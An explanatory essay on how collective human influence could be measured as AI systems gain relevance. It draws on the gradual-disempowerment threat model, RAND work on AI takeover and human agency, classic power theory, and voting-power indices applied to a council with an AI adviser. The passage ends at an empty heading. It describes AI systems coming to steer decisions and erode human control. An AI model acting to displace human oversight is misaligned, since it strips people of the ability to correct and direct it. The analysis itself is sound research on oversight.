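# How collective human influence could be measured

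## What is to be measured, and why anyone wants to measure it

Collective human influence is how much people's choices and preferences, taken together, affect what happens in the world. Political scientists have long compared the influence of different groups, such as voters and parties, or citizens and lobbies. A newer question is how much influence humans have as a whole, as distinct from any one person or from the AI systems they build. It arose because some researchers think this influence could fall a long way while elections, markets and parliaments carry on as usual.

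The demand for a measure began in January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states could stop depending on people, and so stop serving them, without any AI system seizing power. They start from how much these systems depend on people now. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. States need citizens to pay taxes, fill armies and staff offices. Ideas need people to hold them, and beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. These dependencies work as safeguards, although nobody designed them for that purpose. For example, a government that antagonises its own soldiers too much risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, as distinct from explicit alignment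 through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy.

Suppose that AI systems can do most of the work better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps its human staff loses customers to firms that replace theirs. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep their goodwill. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes and can ignore its population. Kulveit makes the same comparison for a general audience in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, since money pays for lobbying, which wins rules that bring in more money. Eventually, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

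*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such forecasts take uninterrupted technological progress for granted and leave out the society that has to absorb the technology. That seems a fair criticism of a forecast, and both sides could use a measure of human influence because they expect it to change differently over time. Those who are worried need the measure more, since they also expect the decline to be hard to see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people in armed forces might cede authority before anyone detects the small losses of control that led there, and adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, say that no widely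 accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher form of this loss of influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps on dividends or a basic income, but have less and less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

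The distinction between relative and absolute forms also applies to the other two systems, culture and states. For culture, the example of the relative form is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Their art is in some ways more vibrant and reaches further than ever, but their cultures are marginal in the states where they live. In the absolute form, people no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them. For states, the relative form still has elections and politicians, but the politicians ask AI systems what to pass, how to draft it and what the existing law is. In the absolute form, no citizen can follow the laws unaided, and the government treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

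Governments already collect statistics that would show much of the absolute form, such as figures on hunger and mortality. The relative form needs its own measure because these statistics don't capture it. Growth, public services and crime rates could all improve while it was happening.

A single figure for "economic influence" hides a choice between measuring the share of spending that humans control and measuring the amount. Suppose the human share of all spending falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows twentyfold and prices stay the same. People can then buy twice as much as before (0.06 × 20 = 1.2, against 0.6), but their share is a tenth of what it was. If they want hospitals, they can pay for twice as many, so they have gained some influence there. But they have very probably lost influence over where the power stations go, or whether the growth should continue at all, because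 on those questions they face rival bidders with the other 94%.

### The metrics on offer

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They also want to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that humans primarily create, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether humans can understand it,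 the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Because they expect a loss of human influence in one of these systems to cause losses in the others, they also want early warning of feedback loops between them, such as through AI's role in lobbying.

They acknowledge that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" against which to measure the degree of alignment. Nobody has an independent way to check a measurement of how far an economy does what people want.

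Another difficulty is distinguishing AI that extends what people can do from AI that displaces them, which Kulveit and colleagues list among their open research questions. The fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make, for example, does not separate the two. When a shop owner hands her stock orders to software, that fraction rises by the same amount whether the software orders just what she would have ordered and leaves her free to plan a second shop, or she no longer understands the orders and could not take the task back if she tried.

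In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests other trends to watch: how often humans override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions an AI system handles. Like the corporate fraction, the override rate is hard to interpret. If doctors at a hospital rarely overrule the software, they may have stopped checking it, or the software may be good. Boudreaux also reports that his own agency has grown with AI in many ways, since he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could.

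### Control, relevance and agency

Part of the trouble is that "human influence" conflates three things. Control is people's ability to steer outcomes, as when they vote a government out or stop buying from a company and something changes because of it. Relevance means that a system needs people in order to function. Agency is the ability to form aims of one's own and pursue them. Boudreaux calls agency in this sense the capacity on which every other value depends.

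A person can have one of these three without another. A conscript in a dictator's army has relevance, since the dictator cannot fight without soldiers, but almost no control. A pensioner in a democracy may contribute little labour that the state depends on but still cast a vote that counts as much as anyone's. A prisoner can have firm plans for her life but no means to affect anything beyond her cell. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in people's real use of language models, also distinguishes a person's disempowerment in a given situation from diminished agency and from deference. It treats civilizational disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

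*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that relevance declines and that control declines as a result. Testing this claim requires measuring the two separately. An index that averaged the AI share of GDP (mostly about relevance) with the effectiveness of elections (about control) would fall if either relevance or control did, so it could not show whether one follows the other. Control may not follow relevance, or may follow it slowly. Citizens whom the state no longer needs might keep their vote for centuries, out of habit and good law, or lose it in a decade. The proposed tests of AI persuasion belong mainly with agency, because they concern what might happen to people's aims before anyone acts on them.

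People can hold influence without exercising it. The political philosopher Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, distinguishes having power from wielding it. Kulveit and colleagues count the threat of revolution among the checks on governments, but a record of what citizens did in a year without a revolt would miss that threat. To find the influence people hold, an observer has to ask what would have happened if they had acted differently, which can't be observed directly.

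The other distinction is between formal influence, which the rules grant, and effective influence, which is the difference someone actually makes once advice, habit and dependence are counted. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, draw a similar distinction within firms, between the right to decide and effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate may propose one. With probability E, the boss learns how good the projects are and picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she knows nothing about them. If the subordinate knows how good they are, which happens with probability e, she then approves the one he prefers, which is worth αB to her on average, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a fraction (1 − E)e of cases, even though the boss always holds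 the formal right to decide.

Rubber-stamping is reasonable for the boss, because she knows too little to choose better and fears choosing worse. If α is close to 1, she also loses almost nothing by approving. Aghion and Tirole also note that a boss with too many decisions to make loses effective control because she has no time to inform herself. The politicians who ask an AI system what the law says are in much the same position, except that the AI system works faster than a human subordinate.

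*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) ties the loss of meaningful influence to growing dependence on AI systems and to losing practical ways to contest or replace them. Two bosses might both get good advice and approve every proposal for a year, but if only one could still read the files or hire someone else, that boss has kept influence the other has lost.

### From a concept to a number

*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a paper on method in political science, describes four levels in getting from words like these to a figure. The top level is the background concept, the full, loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. A researcher chooses and defines one version of these meanings, called the systematized concept. The third level is the indicator, a procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the resulting scores.

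Physical fitness is an everyday example. The background concept includes strength, stamina, flexibility, a slow pulse and not getting out of breath on the stairs. A coach who picks stamina and defines it as the ability to keep up a steady effort has a systematized concept. Her indicator is the distance a person can run in twelve minutes. One runner's score might be 2,400 metres.

Someone might object to the measurement because the runner had a bad knee that day or the track was short. Someone might also object that a weightlifter is fit however he performs on a track, but that is a dispute about the concept of fitness, and a better stopwatch will not settle it. Adcock and Collier separate the two kinds of dispute, and judge whether scores are valid only against the version of the concept that the researcher has chosen. They also let researchers revise the concept in light of the scores. If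 the weightlifter's very low score seems absurd to the coach, she may change her definition of fitness.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the concept it is named after. There are several kinds of evidence for it, but researchers can't gather any of them until they have specified the concept.

Proposals for measuring human influence often give little detail about what is to be measured. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses two concepts. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and disempowerment as the inability to command resources or influence outcomes. Benevolent machines could run an economy that fully satisfied people but gave them no influence over it. The paper's indicators bear sometimes on alignment and sometimes on disempowerment, and the missing reference points are those for alignment in particular. A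 rising AI share of GDP would still be worth knowing about under almost any definition, but two people could agree on the exact share and disagree completely about what had happened to human influence.

### A council of three

A small example makes such disagreements easier to see. A council of three people settles yes-or-no questions by majority vote. An AI adviser has no vote, but it gives all three members the same recommendation before each decision. Each member independently follows the recommendation with probability ε and otherwise votes for their own preference.

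The number ε measures reliance. It comes from Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical study of AI systems that can only give advice. Oberman gives the example of a person who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later she follows the route turn by turn and could not find it alone, though her goals have not changed. In Oberman's model, reliance grows with use and fades with disuse. On the council, it stays fixed at a chosen value from 0 to 1.

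Oberman's model and the council both leave out a third way of responding to advice, which is to learn from it and then make a different plan. For example, a driver advised to make an odd turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and take another road. Real committee members do this all the time. The council therefore separates a member's own judgment from borrowed judgment more sharply than is realistic, but this simplification is needed to calculate anything with it.

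The adviser is either indifferent or faithful. An indifferent adviser ignores what the members want and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend yes or no. A faithful adviser knows what the members want and recommends what most of them prefer.

At ε = 0 the members ignore the adviser, so it makes no difference which one the council has. At ε = 1 the rules still give each human a vote and the adviser none, yet the adviser's recommendation settles every question. The members' wishes then have no effect on the outcome if the adviser is indifferent, while with the faithful adviser most members get what they want every time, though none of them ever overrules it. Whether they still have influence over the council depends on the measure.

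Measures of collective human influence fall into four main families. One counts decisive votes and coalitions, as Moon and Boudreaux do when they ask which groups can settle a decision and how many humans those groups contain. Another compares outcomes with what people prefer and tests whether the outcomes would change if the preferences did. A third measures people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals, which is how Heitzig and Potham (2026) understand human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The fourth, which includes Oberman's work, measures what people can guarantee by their own choices, whatever an adviser or opponent does. Sceptics doubt that any such quantity exists, and *Power and Luck*, which the political theorist Steven Lukes co-wrote, gives one reason: every conception of power, including those offered as purely analytic, carries a particular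 moral and political viewpoint.

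## How social scientists have defined and measured power

People tried to quantify power long before they worried about AI. In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists and sociologists argued about whether small elites ran the country's cities, so they needed a way to tell who had power over whom. They compared people with other people rather than measuring how much influence humans have altogether. Their definitions still apply fairly well to measuring collective influence, and researchers who try to measure it could make the same mistakes.

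### Power as a difference in probabilities

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. He imagines standing on a street corner and ordering every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic left when it would have gone straight on does have power over the drivers.

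Dahl measures the amount of A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂. Here p₁ is the probability that B does x if A takes some action, and p₂ is the probability that B does x if A does not take that action.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative. It is −1 if a son would always stay at home and mow the lawn unasked, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow it.

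The amount of power means little by itself. Dahl also wants to know its base (the resources A can draw on), its means (what A does with them) and its scope (which of B's actions A can affect). With Jones, the base is the right to fail him, the means is the threat to do so, and the scope is his holiday reading. Dahl doubts that anyone can add up power across different scopes and different people. He can get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks no one can say which of them has more power without deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. A single figure for collective human influence would need many such decisions, since it would have to combine people's influence over taxes, music and where power stations are built.

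Dahl limits his definition to relations among people, mostly to keep the task manageable, but the formula also works for the council's AI adviser. Suppose that the adviser is indifferent and that each member, independently of the others, is equally likely to want yes or no. A member then votes as the adviser recommends with probability (1 + ε)/2, because she follows the recommendation with probability ε and otherwise agrees with it by chance half the time. At ε = 0.5 this probability is 0.75, and the chance that at least two of the three members vote that way is 3(0.75)² − 2(0.75)³ = 0.844. The council therefore says yes with probability 0.844 if the adviser recommends yes and 0.156 if it recommends no, so the adviser's M is 0.688. For any level of reliance ε, M = (3ε − ε³)/2. Majority voting magnifies the adviser's power, so M is more than two thirds of its maximum when members follow half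 of the adviser's recommendations.

### Costs and preferences

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, adds two costs that Dahl's measure, M, leaves out. The cost of A's power is what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the strength of A's power is what B would lose by refusing. A professor who paid Jones a thousand dollars to read the book might have the same M as one who threatened him, but the cost of the first professor's power would be much higher.

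Harsanyi's idea of strength helps describe dependence on AI. Suppose two councils both have ε = 0.5, and so give their AI advisers the same M. Members of the first could easily do without their adviser, but members of the second have forgotten how to read a budget and would face weeks of confusion if they ignored theirs. The second adviser's power is stronger in Harsanyi's sense. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to estimate how much worse off each council would be if it rejected its adviser's advice, perhaps by switching the adviser off for a month and observing the effects.

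Another difficulty is that B may adjust to A before A does anything. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to accept. All of them pass, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Bachrach and Baratz's earlier paper, *Two Faces of Power* (1962), gives a real case. The mayor of New Haven, Richard Lee, submitted his plans for rebuilding the city to a citizens' commission, which never vetoed one. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. But Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would reject, so it may have had enough power to keep him from proposing anything it would dislike.

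Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions exclude influence of this kind and influence through the manipulation of information. In his 1975 book, *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. By this definition, the commission had power if Lee would have proposed something else had its members wanted something else, even if the commission did nothing. Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl added A's preferences to his own definition a year later because they made anticipated reactions easier to handle.

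To measure influence by preferences, a researcher has to find out what people want, which is harder than watching what they do, and then show that it made a difference. On the council, with an indifferent adviser and ε = 0.5, switching a member's vote from no to yes raises the chance that the council says yes by 0.375. Switching her preference raises it by only half as much, because half the time she votes as the adviser recommends, whatever she wants. The smaller figure seems the right one for human influence, since people can cast votes that have nothing to do with their wishes.

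### Control of the agenda and of what people want

A list of decisions covers only the questions somebody raised. Bachrach and Baratz argue that power has a second "face", which is keeping awkward questions from coming up. They call this nondecision-making. One of their examples comes from a study of a small American town where the school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet. The town's values were rural, few of its leaders were professionals, and by tradition it made all decisions by unanimous vote. Nobody had outvoted the administrators or vetoed anything, so a count of decisions would have missed their grievances.

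Bachrach and Baratz argue that although researchers can't observe a nondecision, because it did not happen, they can observe the grievance and the customs and rules that keep it down. A measure that took agenda control into account would therefore need a list of the questions people would have liked to raise, so researchers would have to interview them as well as read the minutes. Suppose the council's adviser also set the agenda for each meeting. At ε = 0 the members would settle every question on the agenda for themselves, and the adviser's recommendations would have an M of 0, even if the question of whether to get rid of the adviser never came up.

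In *Power*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2005) argues that people may have no grievance because someone has shaped what they want, through schooling, the mass media or control of information. He calls this the "supreme exercise of power". He therefore rejects Bachrach and Baratz's view that if nobody has a grievance, a researcher has to presume that people agree with how things are. He describes the study of decisions as a one-dimensional view of power. Adding control of the agenda makes it two-dimensional, and adding control over people's wants makes it three-dimensional.

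Evidence for this last kind of power is hard to get, because a researcher who believes that contented people are under someone's control has to say what they would want otherwise. The political scientist Nelson Polsby thought this made the claim impossible to disprove, because an analyst who may decide what a class's real interests are can dismiss any members who disagree as suffering from false consciousness. Lukes answers that people must identify their own interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and independently of whoever has power over them. This makes the claim testable, but only where such conditions exist or someone can create them.

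Steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, put up with badly polluted air, and Lukes treats this as a case of power working against their interests. Baldwin notices that Lukes repeatedly assumes, in parentheses, that cleaner air would not have eliminated any jobs, and says that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". If cleaning the air would have closed the mill, the workers might have accepted the pollution to keep their jobs, even if nobody had influenced them.

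Suppose A gives B good reasons for doing something, and B does it. Lukes is inclined to call this a form of power, because A caused B to act differently, but he is also inclined to say it isn't, because B accepted the reasons for herself. He sees no way of resolving the conflict. The council avoids this problem because its members never think about the adviser's reasons, but anyone studying a real committee would have to decide how to count a member whom the adviser had honestly convinced.

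Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition never excluded agenda control or the shaping of wants, and that the quarrel was mostly about methods. He seems to be right about the formula, since M would still make sense if the action x were "B raises the issue" or, with a little stretching, "B comes to want lower taxes". Researchers usually lack the data to calculate M. Dahl expected this, and ended his paper with an imaginary argument between a theorist and a sceptic who wants to give up the concept of power. The theorist replies that even when nobody can calculate M, it helps to show what is wrong with the cruder measures that people use instead.

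### Counting resources

The easiest crude measure to make is a count of the resources someone has available. For states, the best-known count is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War research project. It averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A state with a tenth of each total would score 0.1.

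In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley criticises the index for counting gross resources. A large, poor country has many people, but it spends most of its output feeding, policing and defending them. In the nineteenth century, China had a bigger economy and army than Britain but still lost wars to it. Beckley suggests multiplying GDP by GDP per head to allow roughly for these costs.

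His correction gives a better estimate of the resources a state has to spare, but a state can have resources without influencing anyone. Dahl calls such resources the base of power and describes them as inert until somebody exploits them. Bachrach and Baratz suggest that the United States may have mistaken the instruments of power for power itself when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government during the Chinese civil war.

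A count of resources on the council would not change as reliance rises, because the members keep the same votes. Indices of voting power would not change either, because researchers calculate them from the voting rules alone. Both measure formal influence, which the members would keep even if they lost all effective influence over the council.

The error could be worse for a whole country, because the score might move in the wrong direction. Energy consumption is one of the index's six components, so a country's score would probably rise if it built many data centres while its citizens lost their say in how it was run.

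### Asking who has power

A researcher can ask well-informed people who has power instead of counting resources. The sociologist Floyd Hunter did this in Atlanta, which he called "Regional City" in *Community Power Structure* (1953). He gave leaders there a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project that required leaders nearly everyone would accept. Hunter concluded that a few men at the top made the important decisions and that most residents had no voice in policy.

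Dahl objected that the question didn't distinguish between kinds of decision. No one could tell from the answers whether the same ten men decided everything, or whether some of them influenced decisions about taxes and others decisions about schools.

A researcher who used Hunter's method on the council would give people a list of three names and get the same three back, however much the council relied on its adviser. Adding the adviser to the list would help, but its score would then depend on whether people had noticed this reliance. Someone who has stopped checking her assistant's directions may also no longer think of it as deciding anything. People could also wrongly credit a faithful adviser with decisions that the members would have made without it.

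### Recording who wins

Dahl preferred to look at actual decisions. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he studied three areas of public life in New Haven: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for office. For each decision he noted who had started a proposal that passed, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposal had failed. He counted each person's successes and defeats. According to Baldwin, this was one of six measures of influence in the book, although the critics paid little attention to the other five.

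Dahl found that different people were influential in each area, rather than a single elite like the one Hunter had found in Atlanta. The two cities may really have differed, but *Two Faces of Power* points to a suspicious pattern across many such studies, in which sociologists regularly found power concentrated and political scientists regularly found it spread out. Bachrach and Baratz concluded that both groups' methods and assumptions had predetermined their findings.

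Dahl had already discovered a serious problem with records of decisions. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They could not find out what each senator had done before a vote, so they used his vote as a substitute. But this method would put at the top what Dahl calls a chameleon, a senator who has no influence on anyone and simply guesses which side will win and votes with it.

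The faithful adviser is a perfect chameleon. It always recommends what most members want, so the council's decisions match its recommendations every time, even at ε = 0, when nobody listens to it. An indifferent adviser's success rate is more informative because it rises with ε, from 50% (pure chance) at ε = 0 to 84% at ε = 0.5 and 100% at ε = 1.

The members' own voting records are even more misleading. With an indifferent adviser, each member votes on the winning side 75% of the time when there is no reliance (ε = 0), 81% at ε = 0.5, and 100% at ε = 1, where all three vote the same way on everything. Someone who had only the minutes would conclude that every member was becoming more successful, although by ε = 1 their wishes had stopped affecting the outcome.

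### Degrees of empowerment

Development agencies sometimes want to know whether a project has given poor people more control over their lives. *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper (Alsop and Heinsohn 2005), defines empowerment as the capacity to make choices and turn them into the outcomes one wants. It uses people's assets to measure what they bring to a choice, and formal and informal institutions to measure what their surroundings allow. It also measures whether a choice exists, whether people use it, and whether using it gets them the outcome they wanted.

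If a village's rules let parents vote for the school committee, the parents have a choice. But some may never vote, and those who do may find that the committee still hires the headmaster's cousin. Recording separately whether the choice exists, whether parents use it and whether they get the result they wanted shows where the problem is. It also lets a researcher notice gradual progress, such as more parents voting, before the school improves. Alsop and Heinsohn want to assess people's dealings with the state, the market and society separately, and at local, intermediate and national levels, because someone with real choices in one setting may have none in another. They also want the variables to suit local conditions, which makes countries harder to compare.

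Council members have the choice at every level of reliance, because nobody takes away their votes. If casting a vote counts as using that choice, they use it every time. If only voting on their own judgment counts, the rate is 1 − ε, which falls to zero as ε rises to 1. This second measure comes closer to effective influence than a list of resources or a record of votes, but a researcher would have to find out how each member reached her decision.

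How often a member gets the outcome she prefers depends on the adviser. With an indifferent adviser, she gets it 75% of the time at ε = 0, 59% at ε = 0.5 and 50% at ε = 1, which is no better than chance. With a faithful adviser, she gets it 75% of the time at every value of ε, although at ε = 1 no member is using her own judgment.

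## Counting decisive votes and coalitions

Measuring influence by how often people get their way overstates the influence of those who are good at guessing the outcome. One remedy is to ask who could have changed the outcome. A person is decisive if changing their choice alone would have changed it. A group is a decisive coalition if it can determine the outcome whenever its members agree. The faithful adviser has no power by this test at ε = 0, because the council would have made the same decision without it.

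There is a strong case for measuring influence by counting decisive votes and coalitions. This doesn't require finding out what people want, since the rules of a parliament or a company board usually make clear whose agreement is enough. It also captures power that people hold but don't use. For example, two council members who could throw out a budget are decisive even in a year when they approve it. The method bears directly on the worry about AI, because AI systems can't settle anything by themselves as long as every decisive coalition contains a human. If a committee stops meeting that condition, somebody must have changed the rules, and an outsider can look up when.

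### Two measures of voting power

The mathematics starts from what political scientists call a simple voting game. Each player votes yes or no, and a rule turns every pattern of votes into a yes or no result. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) gives two conditions for such a game. An extra yes vote can never change the result from yes to no, and both results must be possible.

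A party's power can be out of proportion to its votes, even when there are only a few parties. Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament where 51 votes pass a law. Any two of them have a majority, so the party with 2 seats is exactly as powerful under the rules as either of the big ones.

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the proportion of all possible patterns of votes in which a player is decisive. Each of the three parties scores 1/2, because its vote matters when the other two disagree, which they do in half of the patterns. The measure counts every pattern equally, as if everyone voted by tossing a coin, because it is meant to capture only the power that comes from the rules.

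Abizadeh and Vetta use a game with four players, A, B, C and D, who have 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes. A coalition needs 8 votes to be decisive, so the decisive coalitions are AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. Five of these would fall below 8 votes if A left, three if B left, three if C left, and only one (BCD) if D left. Dividing these counts by 8, the number of ways the other three players can vote, gives the Penrose-Banzhaf scores.

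The Shapley-Shubik index uses the order in which players join. The four players can line up in 24 possible orders, and in each order they say yes one at a time. The pivotal player is the one who first brings the total to 8 or more. A player's index is the fraction of orders in which that player is pivotal.

| Player | Votes | Share of votes | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
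| A | 5 | 36% | 5/8 | 5/12 (42%) |
| B | 4 | 29% | 3/8 | 3/12 (25%) |
| C | 3 | 21% | 3/8 | 3/12 (25%) |
| D | 2 | 14% | 1/8 | 1/12 (8%) |

B's extra vote gives B no more power than C, because it never changes the outcome. A vote can even be worth nothing. From 1958 to 1972, proposals from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers. Luxembourg had one vote, so it could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them. This was impossible, because each of the other five countries had two or four votes and any total would be even.

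Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1, whereas Penrose-Banzhaf scores need not. On the three-member council, each member has a Shapley-Shubik score of 1/3 and a Penrose-Banzhaf score of 1/2. The two differ because the Shapley-Shubik score equals a player's chance of being decisive if all the voters have the same probability of saying yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This assumption suits a body whose members judge proposals by a common standard. They agree more often than people tossing coins, so a single vote is decisive less often.

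For each of these measures, mathematicians have found a set of axioms that only that measure satisfies, but Abizadeh and Vetta say that nobody has justified every axiom in either set. Anyone measuring human influence therefore has to choose between the measures on other grounds. If all the voters are human, the Shapley-Shubik scores add up to 1 even when the body can hardly decide anything.

In 1971, the American sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure that fills this gap. He defined a group's power to act as the number of its decisive coalitions divided by the number of all possible coalitions, including the empty one. The council's power to act is 4/8, because the three pairs and the full council can each pass a proposal. If the council required unanimity, its power to act would fall to 1/8. Humans could hold every vote in the world's institutions and still have little collective influence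 if those institutions required so many people's consent that they rarely acted. Coleman's measure probably exaggerates the problem for real committees, because people who have to agree will bargain until they do.

### Credit for votes that were not needed

If the council votes 3–0 for a proposal, no member is decisive, since it would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted against it. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure therefore gives nobody any credit for the outcome. Abizadeh and Vetta think this confuses making a difference with helping to cause something. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed, but the members' votes did cause it. One could reply that the members caused it together but not individually, but Abizadeh and Vetta find it implausible that a group could cause something if none of its members played any causal role.

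Their recursive measure gives partial credit instead. A decisive voter scores 1 and a voter on the losing side scores 0. For a winning voter who isn't decisive, they take each person on the winning side who could have switched without changing the outcome, work out what the voter would have scored after that switch, and average the results. A 3–0 vote can become 2–1 in three ways, and each member is decisive in two of them, so she scores 2/3. For larger majorities, they repeat the calculation until they reach bare majorities. When all votes have equal weight, a winning voter's score is the size of a bare majority divided by the number of people on the winning side, so a voter in a 5–0 majority scores 3/5.

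A member's power is her average score over all patterns of votes. The council has eight possible patterns. She scores 1 in four of them, 2/3 in the two unanimous ones and 0 in the two where she loses alone, so her power is 2/3.

Abizadeh and Vetta also check that the recursive measure behaves sensibly. For example, a player who is never decisive should have no power, and a bloc should be at least as powerful as any of its members was alone. The recursive measure meets both postulates, but so do the older measures. The measures differ on blockers, voters who can stop a proposal single-handedly. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) tests five postulates about them. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley-Shubik index fails two, while the recursive measure satisfies all five.

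Some of these postulates limit how much power a bloc containing a blocker can gain by forming. If the three-member council required unanimity, each member would have a Penrose-Banzhaf score of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If the three merged into one person, that person would score 1, so merging would seem to create power. With the recursive measure, each member starts at 5/12, and their total of 15/12 already exceeds the merged person's score of 1.

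Blockers matter for AI because a manager becomes one when a company's AI systems can act only with her approval. Suppose a decision needs the consent of one manager and ten AI systems. The manager's Penrose-Banzhaf score is 1/1024, since she is decisive only if all ten systems say yes. This is far too low for someone who can stop any decision. Her recursive score and her Shapley-Shubik index are both about 0.09, which is probably still too low in practice. If the ten systems nearly always agree to go ahead, her decision nearly always settles the matter. Measuring this requires information about how the systems actually vote, as well as the rules.

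### Whether numbers on one's side add to one's power

Measures that use such information are called a posteriori, and Abizadeh uses one to argue that people gain power when others tend to vote with them. If he is right, each member of a permanent majority has more power than each member of a permanent minority, even though their votes count equally. Ingham and Kolodny disagree in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (2023). They imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. No individual on either side is ever decisive. Partial credit doesn't show a difference in individual power either, because a black voter who switched sides would get almost the same credit as a white voter, about 0.75.

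Abizadeh's argument works only if a white voter who had voted no would still have been in the majority. That might be so if whatever changed his vote had also changed the other white voters' votes. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual because it changes the past as well as the choice. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning with the example of a man who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. If he had not prayed, the forecast would have been different and it would probably have stayed dry, but he obviously can't make it rain. To find out what power he has, one has to keep the forecast fixed and change only the prayer.

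Without backtracking, a voter who is usually in the minority can even have more power than one who is usually in the majority. In another of Ingham and Kolodny's examples, voter 1 usually faces a majority of four. With probability p, which is less than 1/2, voters 2 and 3 join her and the vote is 3–2. Voter 5 is always on the opposite side. If p = 0.4, voter 1 is outvoted 60% of the time. But her expected score is 0.4 if she votes the way she prefers and 0.76 if she votes the other way, compared with 0.45 and 0.3 for voter 5. Her lower score is above his lower score, and her higher score is above his higher score. Ingham and Kolodny compare yes votes with yes votes and no votes with no votes, and find that voter 1 scores higher on both whenever p is above 3/23. She has this advantage because she casts the deciding vote more often.

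Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that political equality could mean equal power of this kind. Imagine three voters who always vote together because of their shared background. One starts to think for himself, while the other two keep voting together. By Abizadeh and Vetta's scoring, his expected score falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and each of theirs rises to 5/6. (Ingham and Kolodny give 1/6 and 2/3, because they score a unanimous vote of three as 1/3, but his score is still lower than theirs.) A council member who stopped following the adviser while her colleagues kept doing so would also lose half her score. It would be odd for a measure of human influence to count her independence as a loss of influence.

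This objection applies to scores for individuals. Ingham and Kolodny accept that, in their example, the white majority as a group is always decisive and the black minority as a group never is. Collective human influence is about a group, so it may be better to look at coalitions directly.

### RAND's coalition model

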